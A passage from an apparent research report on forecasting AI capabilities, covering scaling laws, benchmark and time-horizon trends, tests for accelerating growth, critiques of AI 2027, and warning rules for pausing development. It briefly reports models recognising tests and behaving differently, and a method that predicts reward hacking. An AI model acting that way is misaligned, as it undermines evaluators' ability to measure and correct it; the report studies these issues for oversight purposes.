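The data used to measure the loss can also reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, using a test of questions about conversations. Models trained on one collection did better when compared at the same loss on web text, but worse when compared at the same loss on program code. Some irregular results, though, may arise because a study covers too narrow a range of losses. One task appeared to have no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but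 a trend emerged in another study with a wider range.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. This team at Apple skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to computation, arguing that going through the loss compounds the errors of two fits. With Q for accuracy (corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests), their equation is

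−log Q = A/C^α

where A and α differ between benchmarks. They predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much computation as any model in the fit. Over 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the 39%. The Apple team controlled the training method and excluded results less than five points above chance from the fit. It also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7 in training computation, which is about 15 months of growth at the recent rate. Within those limits, a developer can forecast a score well. But the method can't forecast a skill that small models lack entirely, because they provide no usable results to fit.

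Newer methods also do well on average. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports low errors on 14 benchmarks, using a formula based on validation losses (losses on text kept out of training). *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained to extend accuracy curves. The network's average error on 66 tasks is 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped scaling law. However, it uses the model's accuracy so far, so it can help only once a training run is under way.

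### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the system must get all of them right. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability q^20. The table also shows a task with 100 steps.

| Success at each step | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 12% | under 0.1% |
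| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

When the success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 99%, the success rate on a 20-step task rises from about one in eight to about four in five. Someone who tested only whole tasks would report a jump, even if the success rate on single steps had improved smoothly.

Measuring single steps helps, but the forecast has to be very precise. If a developer predicts a 98% success rate per step and is off by up to one percentage point in either direction, the success rate on a 20-step task could be anywhere from 54% to 82%.

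Early progress can also be invisible. A system that gets 60% of steps right and one that gets 70% right would very probably both score zero on a hundred such tasks. A score of zero therefore doesn't show how far a system is from its first success. Partial credit for completed steps would distinguish the two systems.

Real tasks are less regular than this. A system that notices and fixes its mistakes will do better than the table shows, while a single very hard step can block the whole task. Partial credit also doesn't smooth out every jump, since Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that some remain under other ways of scoring.

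### Forecasts from models that already exist

Training a series of small models costs money, and the results apply to only one training method. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead used the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, 2024). They calculated the weighted average of the scores that best captures the differences between models. This average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and adding two more weighted averages raised that to about 97%. Within each family, the first average rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, but capability at the same amount of computation differed between families.

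Ruan and colleagues report that they could use models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks over several steps. But their equation requires the new model's scores on simpler tests, so it mostly predicts scores on hard tests from scores on easy ones. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster also has to know how efficiently its model family uses computation.

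In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted a model's benchmark score from its release date. They fitted a straight line from the date to the model's Elo rating in Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, and an S-curve from the rating to the benchmark score. They tested the method on 38 older models by forecasting later models from earlier ones. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 points, compared with 11.9 points for forecasts made directly from training computation.

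The date may work better because it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in computation. But like any trend extrapolation, a forecast based on the date can't show the effect of cutting computation. The trial was also a weak test of long-range forecasts, since some of its windows covered only two months.

The team published these forecasts for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Simple harness | Best public harness |
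|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | – |

Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for SWE-bench Verified is hard to check because a model's score on the benchmark can differ from its actual ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, the 27.6% that models often failed to solve. Models therefore usually solved the other 72%, well above the forecast of 54%, although that forecast assumed a simple harness. OpenAI also found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A system that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, below the higher forecast of 87%. Scores could also be too high, because leading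 models had seen some of the problems in training.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied the scores attainable with a given amount of pre-training computation, rather than the scores of a typical model. For each amount, they estimated the score that only 2% of fully trained models exceed. With 10^24 arithmetic operations, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a test of difficult mathematics.

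Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, usually three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising as training methods improved and the same amount of computation produced more skill. A law based only on computation would not have predicted this. They tested only amounts of computation that the earlier models had covered, so the results can't support a forecast for a much larger training run.

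### From a score to what the system does in use

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the information available to it as it works. A forecast that a model would reach 80% by that day would have been correct only with the second harness.

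Older models show the same effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness of Pimpale and colleagues, but 62.2% with the best public one. On their trend, models would reach 90% around March 2026 with the best harnesses, but not until January 2028 with a simple one. Better elicitation was therefore equivalent to almost two years of model progress. The difference was only about six months on Cybench, where outsiders had put less work into elicitation.

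People can improve a model's harness after release without new training. A developer who forecasts only what the model will do on release day may therefore choose safeguards that later prove too weak. The developer should allow for later gains and repeat the tests when better harnesses appear.

The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) treats this relation as a separate scaling law. In the 20-step example, a system with 95% success at each step completes the task 36% of the time. An attacker who makes five independent attempts with it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

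Testers can't be sure they have used the best harness, the right prompts or enough attempts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in a safety assessment is typically a lower bound on the harm a model could do. A forecast based on such assessments will have the same gaps.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested. In one OpenAI training run, the recognition rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use, and the score doesn't show by how much. Forecasters can't correct for this by adding a constant, because the rate changes during training.

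Even with a fixed model and harness, a score depends on the age of the test. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares scores on data from different years. Two GPT-5.6 models scored lower on newer data in one dataset and higher in another. The latest year's score was the best single-year predictor of the next year's score, and relying on older scores made large errors more likely.

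Replacing a benchmark can change what a forecast predicts. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both its old and new task sets. When the time horizon doubled on the old set, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A forecast made on the old scale therefore has to be converted, and seven systems are too few to estimate the conversion precisely.

### The record of expert forecasts

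Before GPT-4's release, one forecaster estimated the model's loss and used it to predict a score of 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The previous record was 75.2%, so the forecaster had predicted little more than a third of the gain.

Experts have also underestimated progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports that in one case experts forecast 14% on hard programming problems and the result was 33%. The institute adds a caveat about the problem sets, and if these differed in difficulty, part of the gap would reflect the test rather than faster progress.

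Two cases are too few to show that forecasters always guess too low. The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, for example, may have been too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives two reasons forecasts can err in either direction. Extrapolation misses both breakthroughs and plateaus, and scores can rise because test questions have leaked into the training data, even when the underlying skill has not improved.

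AI systems don't yet offer a better alternative. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well language models could forecast a run's later scores from its earlier results. Across the data sources, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 reliably beat the simplest forecast, that the score won't change. When scores stayed flat, the models predicted gains.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports AI models' forecasts of future benchmark scores. Their predictions for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, cluster near the maximum. This agreement means little because models already score so high that there is hardly any room for the predictions to differ.

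### A particular dangerous skill and its date

Forecasters do better on averages than on individual tasks. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which David Owen could predict average performance on a large collection of tasks, but not performance on single ones. One reason is that errors partly cancel in an average. If forecasts for 50 tasks are each off by about 10 points, and the errors are independent, the average is off by only about 1.4 points. Averaging doesn't help when a new training method raises all the scores at once.

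A regulator may need to know whether a system could do one specific task, such as breaking into a particular kind of network. With only one task, a forecaster can't average scores across tasks, and the models available for the forecast may all score zero.

One promising way to predict a skill is to train small models further on the relevant task, which makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Snell and colleagues used this to predict whether a skill would appear in models with up to four times as much computation. At the recent growth rate, computation quadruples in 10 to 12 months, which is enough time to build some safeguards. To predict a dangerous skill this way, though, the developer would have to train small models to have it.

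Other methods give warnings during a run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to predict when a skill will appear, and reports no false alarms in 18 runs designed so that the skill could not appear. With only 18 runs, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that predicts later reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it. Given one case that leads to reward hacking and one that doesn't, the method rates the first as riskier 82% of the time.

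Predicting harm to people requires one more step, because a model may know something dangerous without making its users much more capable. Studies with human participants can measure this increase, but they take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a shortcut, which is to estimate the increase for a new model from its scores on public benchmarks:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

U is the increase in a user's harmful capability, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is the weight of that benchmark. To estimate five weights, researchers would need results from at least five models, and from many more to get reliable values. Each result would require a study with human participants on the same kind of harm. The formula is a proposed starting point and has not yet been tested as a forecasting method.

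The date is even harder to predict. An error of 5 points in the predicted score shifts the predicted date by three months if the score rises by 20 points a year, but by two and a half years if it rises by 2 points a year. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI systems to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That forecast would have given a developer little help in deciding when to start work on a safeguard that had to be ready before then.

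Forecasts of loss and average scores can help developers detect dangerous skills if they record the forecasts, the evaluation harness and the expected error before the training run. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped registering predictions in advance would become a common goal in the field. If the loss or the average score turns out much better than forecast, the developer has a reason to test for dangerous skills earlier than planned. A result that matches the forecast is weaker evidence, because a single skill can improve suddenly while the average improves as predicted.

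## Telling from data whether growth is accelerating

When a model beats its forecast, the forecast may only have been poor. A developer also needs to know whether growth is accelerating, because a strengthening feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would make every later forecast too low as well. Detecting acceleration requires a series of measurements over time, and the existing series are short and noisy.

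### The moving-slope test

Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate the feedback exponent p directly. If capability follows dA/dt = kA^p, then taking logarithms gives

log(dA/dt) = log k + p · log A

A plot of the log of the growth rate against the log of capability is therefore a straight line with slope p. An operator measures capability at a series of dates, calculates the growth rate between neighbouring dates, and fits a line to the points in a recent window, such as the past year. The window moves forward as new results come in. A slope above 1 is evidence of runaway growth.

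The fitted slope p̂ has a standard error s, and the operator concludes that p is above 1 only if

p̂ − 1.645s > 1

This rule gives a false alarm in 5% of cases when p is exactly 1. The error estimate uses the Newey–West method, which allows for noise that varies in size or carries over from one date to the next. The 5% rate applies to a single test, so an operator who runs the test on 20 separate windows has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

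Errors in the capability measure distort the result in the other direction, making growth look safer than it is. If a fifth of the variation in log A is measurement error, a true slope of 1.2 will be estimated at about 0.96 on average. Calculating growth rates from the same measurements lowers the estimate further, since a reading that is too high makes the next gain look too small. To correct for this, Jafari and colleagues suggest smoothing the series or using a second measure of capability with unrelated errors.

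### How many observations the test needs

The number of observations m required for the test is roughly

m = (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / (δ² τ²)

Here δ is how far the exponent is above 1, τ is the spread of log A within the window, and σ is the scatter of the log growth rates around the fitted line. Jafari and colleagues define σ as the total spread of the log growth rates, but the standard formula uses the scatter around the line. The two z values are 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

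Suppose σ and τ are equal and the true exponent is 1.2. The formula then gives 2.487² / 0.2², or about 155 independent observations.

| True exponent | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 620 |
| 1.2 | 155 |
| 1.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 7 |

About two dozen models have set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index since March 2023. Under the same assumptions, that is enough data to detect an exponent of about 1.5, so the test would reliably detect only a fast explosion.

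Real data are much noisier than this calculation assumes. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists o1-mini at 136.6 points in September 2024, o1 at 142.7 in December, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 in March 2025 and o3 at 147.1 in April. The growth rates between successive models are about 23, 7 and 55 points a year, which differ by a factor of eight even though the index rose by less than 8% over the whole period. The 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 142.6 to 147.3, includes the central estimates for both o1 and o3. Averaging over half-years would remove some of the noise but leave only about seven observations.

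Testing a model every day during training would give a developer 155 results in about five months, but far fewer independent observations, because results from neighbouring days would be nearly the same. The results would also show how one model learns, whereas p describes how better AI speeds up the research that produces later models. Logging electrical power every second wouldn't help either, because the test for acceleration also requires separate measurements of capability.

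### How little early data show

Even perfect measurements can't separate exponential from faster-than-exponential growth at first. The table shows solutions of dA/dt = A^p, with A starting at 1 and time in years. For p = 1 the solution is e^t, and for p = 1.2 it is (1 − 0.2t)^(−5), which reaches infinity at year 5.

| Year | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
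| 3 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the curves are 12% apart, but this comparison assumes that k is known to be 1. In practice, an analyst has to estimate k from the same data, which makes the difference harder to detect. If capability rose from 1 to 3.05 over the year, the analyst could fit a slightly faster exponential through both values. At six months, that exponential would be only 3% above the true curve.

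After two years, an exponential fitted in the same way would miss the one-year value by about 18%. An analyst with a good capability measure could detect that error, three years before capability becomes infinite in the model. If the measure is off by 20%, the analyst would have to wait longer, and capability rises almost eightfold in the third year.

### Why a safe result does not certify safety

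Jafari and colleagues take p ≤ 1 as their null hypothesis. If the test doesn't reject it over a sustained period, and a separate upper limit on growth holds, they consider the absence of a runaway certified. However, a test can fail to reject a false hypothesis because there are too few data.

Suppose again that p is 1.2 and that σ and τ are equal. The test misses the runaway in 20% of cases with 155 observations, about 75% with 24, and about 84% with 10. So an operator who collects less data is more likely to pass, which is a bad incentive if operators must pass to continue a training run.

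The obvious fix is to reverse the burden of proof by requiring p̂ + 1.645s to be below 1. Jafari and colleagues state a condition like this elsewhere in their paper. With 24 observations, the estimated slope would then have to be below about 0.66. Exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, would fail this stricter test 95% of the time, however many observations there were. An operator whose systems improve exponentially would therefore rarely obtain the certificate.

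Ord raises an objection that more data wouldn't remove. Whether growth meets the blow-up condition depends on an integral over every level of capability up to infinity. The part of the integral observed so far equals the time that has passed, which is finite whether or not a singularity lies ahead, so whether the condition is met depends entirely on the part nobody has observed.

A correctly measured exponent may not predict later growth, as two invented systems that start at A = 1 show. The first follows dA/dt = A^1.2 until A reaches 1,000, after 3.7 years, and then grows in proportion to A, doubling every nine weeks. Precise measurements over the first 3.7 years would give an exponent of 1.2, yet capability never becomes infinite, as it would if that exponent lasted. The second system follows dA/dt = A^0.8 until A reaches 1,000, when its exponent rises to 2. Measurements would show no sign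 of runaway growth for almost 15 years, and capability would reach infinity four years later.

The upper limit in the certificate is meant to deal with the unobserved part. Jafari and colleagues require

dA/dt ≤ Φ(A) · φ(t)

where φ is a ceiling set by power, memory and bandwidth, and Φ describes how the limit changes with capability. If the integral of 1/Φ(A) up to infinity is itself infinite, and φ stays within bounds, growth can't be singular. That argument is valid, and it would answer Ord if someone knew Φ at every level. But they estimate Φ by regression on past measurements, so its shape above the highest level measured is an extrapolation.

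The ceiling φ also includes a conversion factor, the most capability a system can gain per bit it processes. No meter measures this factor, so controls that rely on the certificate depend on an unverified number.

Jafari and colleagues add that a runaway would first require a break in the trend, and they would repeat the test after each break. In the second invented system, the break comes at year 15. Continued monitoring could detect it, but the earlier certificates would not have indicated that it was coming, and at most four years would remain.

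### What the slope can still show

Ord still counts a measured slope above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a slope below 1 as limited evidence against it. An analyst who assumes that growth follows a power law can draw a firmer conclusion, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption. Ord would also consider how the slope has been changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

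His example of a misleading pattern is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Economists' usual equation would suggest hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite.

On that curve, the local exponent is 1 + 10/t². It is about 2.1 after three months and 1.07 after twelve. A perfect slope test would find p above 1 at every date, although no singularity is coming. On a hyperbola the exponent would stay constant, so its fall towards 1 is a useful clue. (Capability would still have grown about 1,300-fold in the first year, and a regulator would have every reason to intervene.)

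### METR's doubling times

Because the exponent depends on the scale, analysts of real data usually ask a simpler question, which is whether the doubling time is getting shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times for the 50% time horizon:

| Start of the data | Old task set | New task set | Growth per year, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
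| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(For the 2019 row, METR combined the new estimates with old ones for models released before 2023.) Forecasts depend heavily on the starting date. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, about five doublings short of a working month. On these trends, a model would reach a one-month horizon after about 14, 21 or 32 months.

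Later starting dates give shorter doubling times on both task sets, but the new set makes the speed-up look larger. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 54 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old tasks and 91 times on the new ones. The ratio rose because the GPT-4 estimate fell and the Opus estimate rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The evidence for a speed-up has grown stronger over time. An earlier version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues, left out the shortest tasks and found that the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's first hint of faster growth in 2024 relied on only six data points. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the earlier paper's main authors, reported that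 horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the earlier paper's publication, compared with the roughly 2.4-fold growth expected from doubling every seven months.

METR also corrected its values in March 2026, because its curve-fitting method had included a penalty that made the fitted success rates fall too gently as tasks got longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, but it doesn't give new doubling times. As a rough check, a 20% cut to the last value in a two-year series would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 92 days. The correction is far too small to explain the difference between 89 and 196 days.

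Other modelling choices matter more. They mostly affect estimates for the newest models, which largely determine whether growth appears to be accelerating. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours. Leaving out the public tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, and also adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths lowers it to about 5 hours 20 minutes, although that adjustment is very uncertain. The total reduction is just over one doubling, or about three and a half months of progress at the fast rate. An error of that size hardly changes a six-year trend, but within a single year it could hide a real speed-up or create a false one.

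Critics have also pointed out that the estimates rely on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks that are one to four hours long, the range that leading models were passing through in 2025. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second model came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. It concludes that METR's data show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods.

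These data can't show which equation is right either. METR prefers an exponential because that curve fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to newer data that end with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. One is an exponential, two grow faster, and one levels off. All four predict success on individual tasks almost equally well, with an average squared error of 0.067, but their forecasts differ greatly.

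Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the other shapes wouldn't fit the earlier trend well. The post's author then refitted all four to the full series, and their scores were even closer together than before. None of the smooth curves fit a visible bend in the series well.

For every starting date in METR's table, the horizon has grown at least 3.6-fold a year on average, and growth since 2024 has been faster than the average since 2019. The 89-day figure depends on the window chosen, and the table doesn't show whether the doubling time is still getting shorter.

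### Epoch's finding of a faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI's index shows a similar change. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, though it describes index values from before 2023 as very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the yearly rate rose by 90%, and finds that METR's series accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

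The shape of the change matters for the feedback question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves to data since 2023 and checks how well each predicts observations left out of the fit. Three of its four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, two separate straight lines fit better than any other curve tested, including a hyperbola. So progress appears to have sped up once and then continued at a steady, faster pace.

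Newer data from Epoch AI also show no clear acceleration. The best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. If feedback from AI research were strongly affecting the index, the line should have started to bend upwards. Noise could still be hiding a slight bend, and a straight line on this index may correspond to exponential growth on another scale.

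A change in training methods could explain a single jump in pace. Epoch points to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning. Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024. But the dates don't match well, because *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* places the break in METR's series in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. It also notes that several models without reasoning are on the faster trend.

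If reinforcement learning did cause the speed-up, the faster growth may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that developers could quickly increase spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their budgets, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that spending takes up a sizeable share.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that Epoch's and METR's results could agree because they share the same measurement error, since people build benchmarks with existing models in mind. If testers add many tasks just beyond what current models can do, and developers then train for those tasks, both series would speed up even if the pace of progress elsewhere hadn't changed. The agreement would be more convincing if it included a measure whose tasks nobody had chosen in response to recent models.

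Private data can help, but outsiders then have to trust whoever sees the data. According to Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment dated 5 November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The assessment's benchmark trend used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and included unreleased models. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

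### AI 2027's timelines model and its successor

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is an example of forecasters having to choose a growth curve without conclusive data. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. The accompanying timelines forecast, led by Eli Lifland, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a system that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply.

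The forecast used two methods. The first extended METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon was long enough for such a system. The second estimated when AI systems would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. Both methods randomly sampled uncertain inputs many times to produce a range of dates, and both assumed that AI would speed up research along the way.

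In the first method, some simulations used an exponential curve, and many others used a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together take 50 months, because 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach 125 years of working time, ignoring any extra speed-up from AI help.

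| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 1 second | 30 | 149 months | 48 months |
| 1 millisecond | 40 | 199 months | 49 months |

On the shrinking curve, the starting horizon barely affects the arrival date. Starting from a one-millisecond horizon instead of a 15-minute one would delay arrival by only five months.

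This was the main complaint in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a blogger who writes as titotal. The post argued that the early dates came much more from the assumed curve than from METR's data, that little evidence supported the curve, and that it fitted past progress badly. A rough calculation supports the last point. If the curve is run backwards from a five-month doubling, the previous ten doublings take almost eight years, but at METR's average pace since 2019 ten doublings take about five and a half.

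The sample-size formula leads to the same conclusion. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the feedback exponent is about 1.15, since 2^(1−1.15) is about 0.9. Detecting that exponent would take about 270 independent observations, even with σ and τ equal, and METR's original series had 33 models.

Lifland replied that he and his co-authors had reasons for the curve besides its fit to the data. A system that could do every task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. He also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. He accepted some of the technical criticisms, and he and his co-authors revised the model.

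The reply gives a plausible reason why horizons would eventually grow faster. It doesn't show that the speed-up had started by 2025 or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, and the dates depend on both. As Ord pointed out, an infinite horizon would not mean infinite intelligence.

The same group released a new version, the AI Futures Model, at the end of 2025. It relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar date, so slower growth in computing power makes the predicted dates later. It also models research in more detail, with separate terms for computing power, human researchers, AI coding and "research taste", the judgement needed to choose good experiments. In the model, AI automates coding first and research taste later, and both feed back into algorithmic progress. The new model predicted full automation of coding roughly three or more years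 later than the old one, mainly because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point.

This structure addresses part of the criticism because it lets a user ask what a cut in computing power would do. But the user still has to choose how much extra effective compute each further doubling of the time horizon requires, and METR's data series is too short to determine that.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows how much forecasts depend on the shape of the growth curve. It takes a horizon of 125 years as the AI Futures threshold for an automated coder. Its two faster-than-exponential curves, weighted equally, reach an 80% horizon of that length on average in June 2030 for tasks of typical difficulty, or in April 2031 if the calculation also allows for unusually hard tasks. The exponential curve reaches it about 1.7 years later in both cases, and the curve that levels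 off almost never does.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that the quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. At that pace, progress forecast to take two years would take about three.

Publishing the grades was good practice, because forecasters have to check their predictions to find out which assumptions failed. But one year of results can't show whether progress at 65% of the forecast pace reflects steady exponential growth or an accelerating curve that started later than expected.

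## Turning a forecast into a decision to test, slow or stop

Developers have to decide when to test, slow down or stop before they know which growth curve AI capability is following. They can still plan by working backwards from the dangerous level of capability, allowing for response time and measurement error.

### A warning rule

The following rule is simple arithmetic, not a standard from the literature. A developer that has set a capability threshold should start to respond when the number of doublings left before the threshold equals

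(response time + test interval + reporting delay) / doubling time + measurement error

where the measurement error is also in doublings. The response time is how long the developer needs to get a safeguard working or bring development to a halt. The test interval counts because capability may pass the warning level the day after a test, and nobody will notice until the next one. The reporting delay runs from the test to a decision by someone with the authority to act. An error of one doubling means that the true capability could be twice the measured value.

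Suppose these times are 6, 3 and 1 months, capability doubles every four months, and the error is one doubling. The rule gives 10/4 + 1 = 3.5 doublings. Since 2^3.5 is about 11, the developer has to act when measured capability reaches about one eleventh of the threshold. If capability doubles every two months instead, the rule gives six doublings, and the developer has to act at one sixty-fourth of the threshold.

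The table applies the same delays and error to METR's three doubling times. The threshold is a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), chosen only for illustration.

| Start of the data | Doubling time | Share of the threshold at which to act | Time horizon at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1/6 | 28 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1/10 | 17 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1/21 | 8 hours |

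METR's current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, so a developer who trusted either of the slower trends couldn't reliably tell when a model had reached the warning level. Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, had already passed the warning level for the fastest trend.

A developer that tests more often or responds faster can act later. With a four-month doubling time, testing monthly instead of quarterly raises the warning level from one eleventh of the threshold to one eighth. If tests stay quarterly but the developer builds most of the safeguard in advance, so that the response takes one month instead of six, the warning level rises to about one fifth.

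The rule assumes the doubling time stays constant while the developer responds. A mild speed-up makes little difference. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the warning level falls from one eleventh to about one thirteenth. But if each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model, all the remaining doublings together take eight months, so every threshold, however high, would be crossed before a ten-month response was complete.

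### The costs of false and missed alarms

A false alarm delays a useful system and may cause its developer to lose ground to rivals. Staff and regulators may also take the next alarm less seriously. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, adds a political drawback, which is that a regulator able to halt all AI development would hold enormous power. A missed alarm leaves a system past the threshold without a safeguard, and some of the resulting harm may be permanent.

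*Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion post to EleutherAI's work, points out that people may underreact if AI is hard to manage and may impose pauses that achieve nothing if it is easy to manage. Uncertainty makes both errors more likely.

Let p be the probability that capability reaches the threshold before the safeguard is ready, M the cost of a missed alarm and F the cost of a false one. If acting in time prevents the whole harm, acting is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

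p > F / (F + M)

If a missed alarm does 19 times as much harm as a false one, the developer should act at a probability of 5%. The median forecast is then too late a date to plan around, because there is a 50% chance that the capability arrives earlier. Suppose the median arrival date is 18 months away, the 90% interval runs from 9 to 40 months, and the total delay is ten months. Planning around the median would leave the developer eight months to spare, but there is a 5% chance that the capability arrives within nine months, so the developer should already have started.

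The less harm an action would do if it proved unnecessary, the earlier a warning can justify it. If an unnecessary slowdown would do a nineteenth as much harm as a missed alarm, slowing down is worthwhile once the probability of danger reaches 5%, while a full stop that would do a quarter as much harm is worthwhile only from 20%. An extra round of tests does so little harm that almost any sign of trouble justifies it, but testing prevents harm only if someone acts on the results.

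A forecast can be too pessimistic if a developer chooses a pessimistic value for each input separately. If three independent inputs each have a 5% chance of being worse than the chosen value, the chance that all three are worse is one in 8,000. It is better to combine the uncertainties first and then take the pessimistic end of the resulting range of dates.

### Formal models of when to pause

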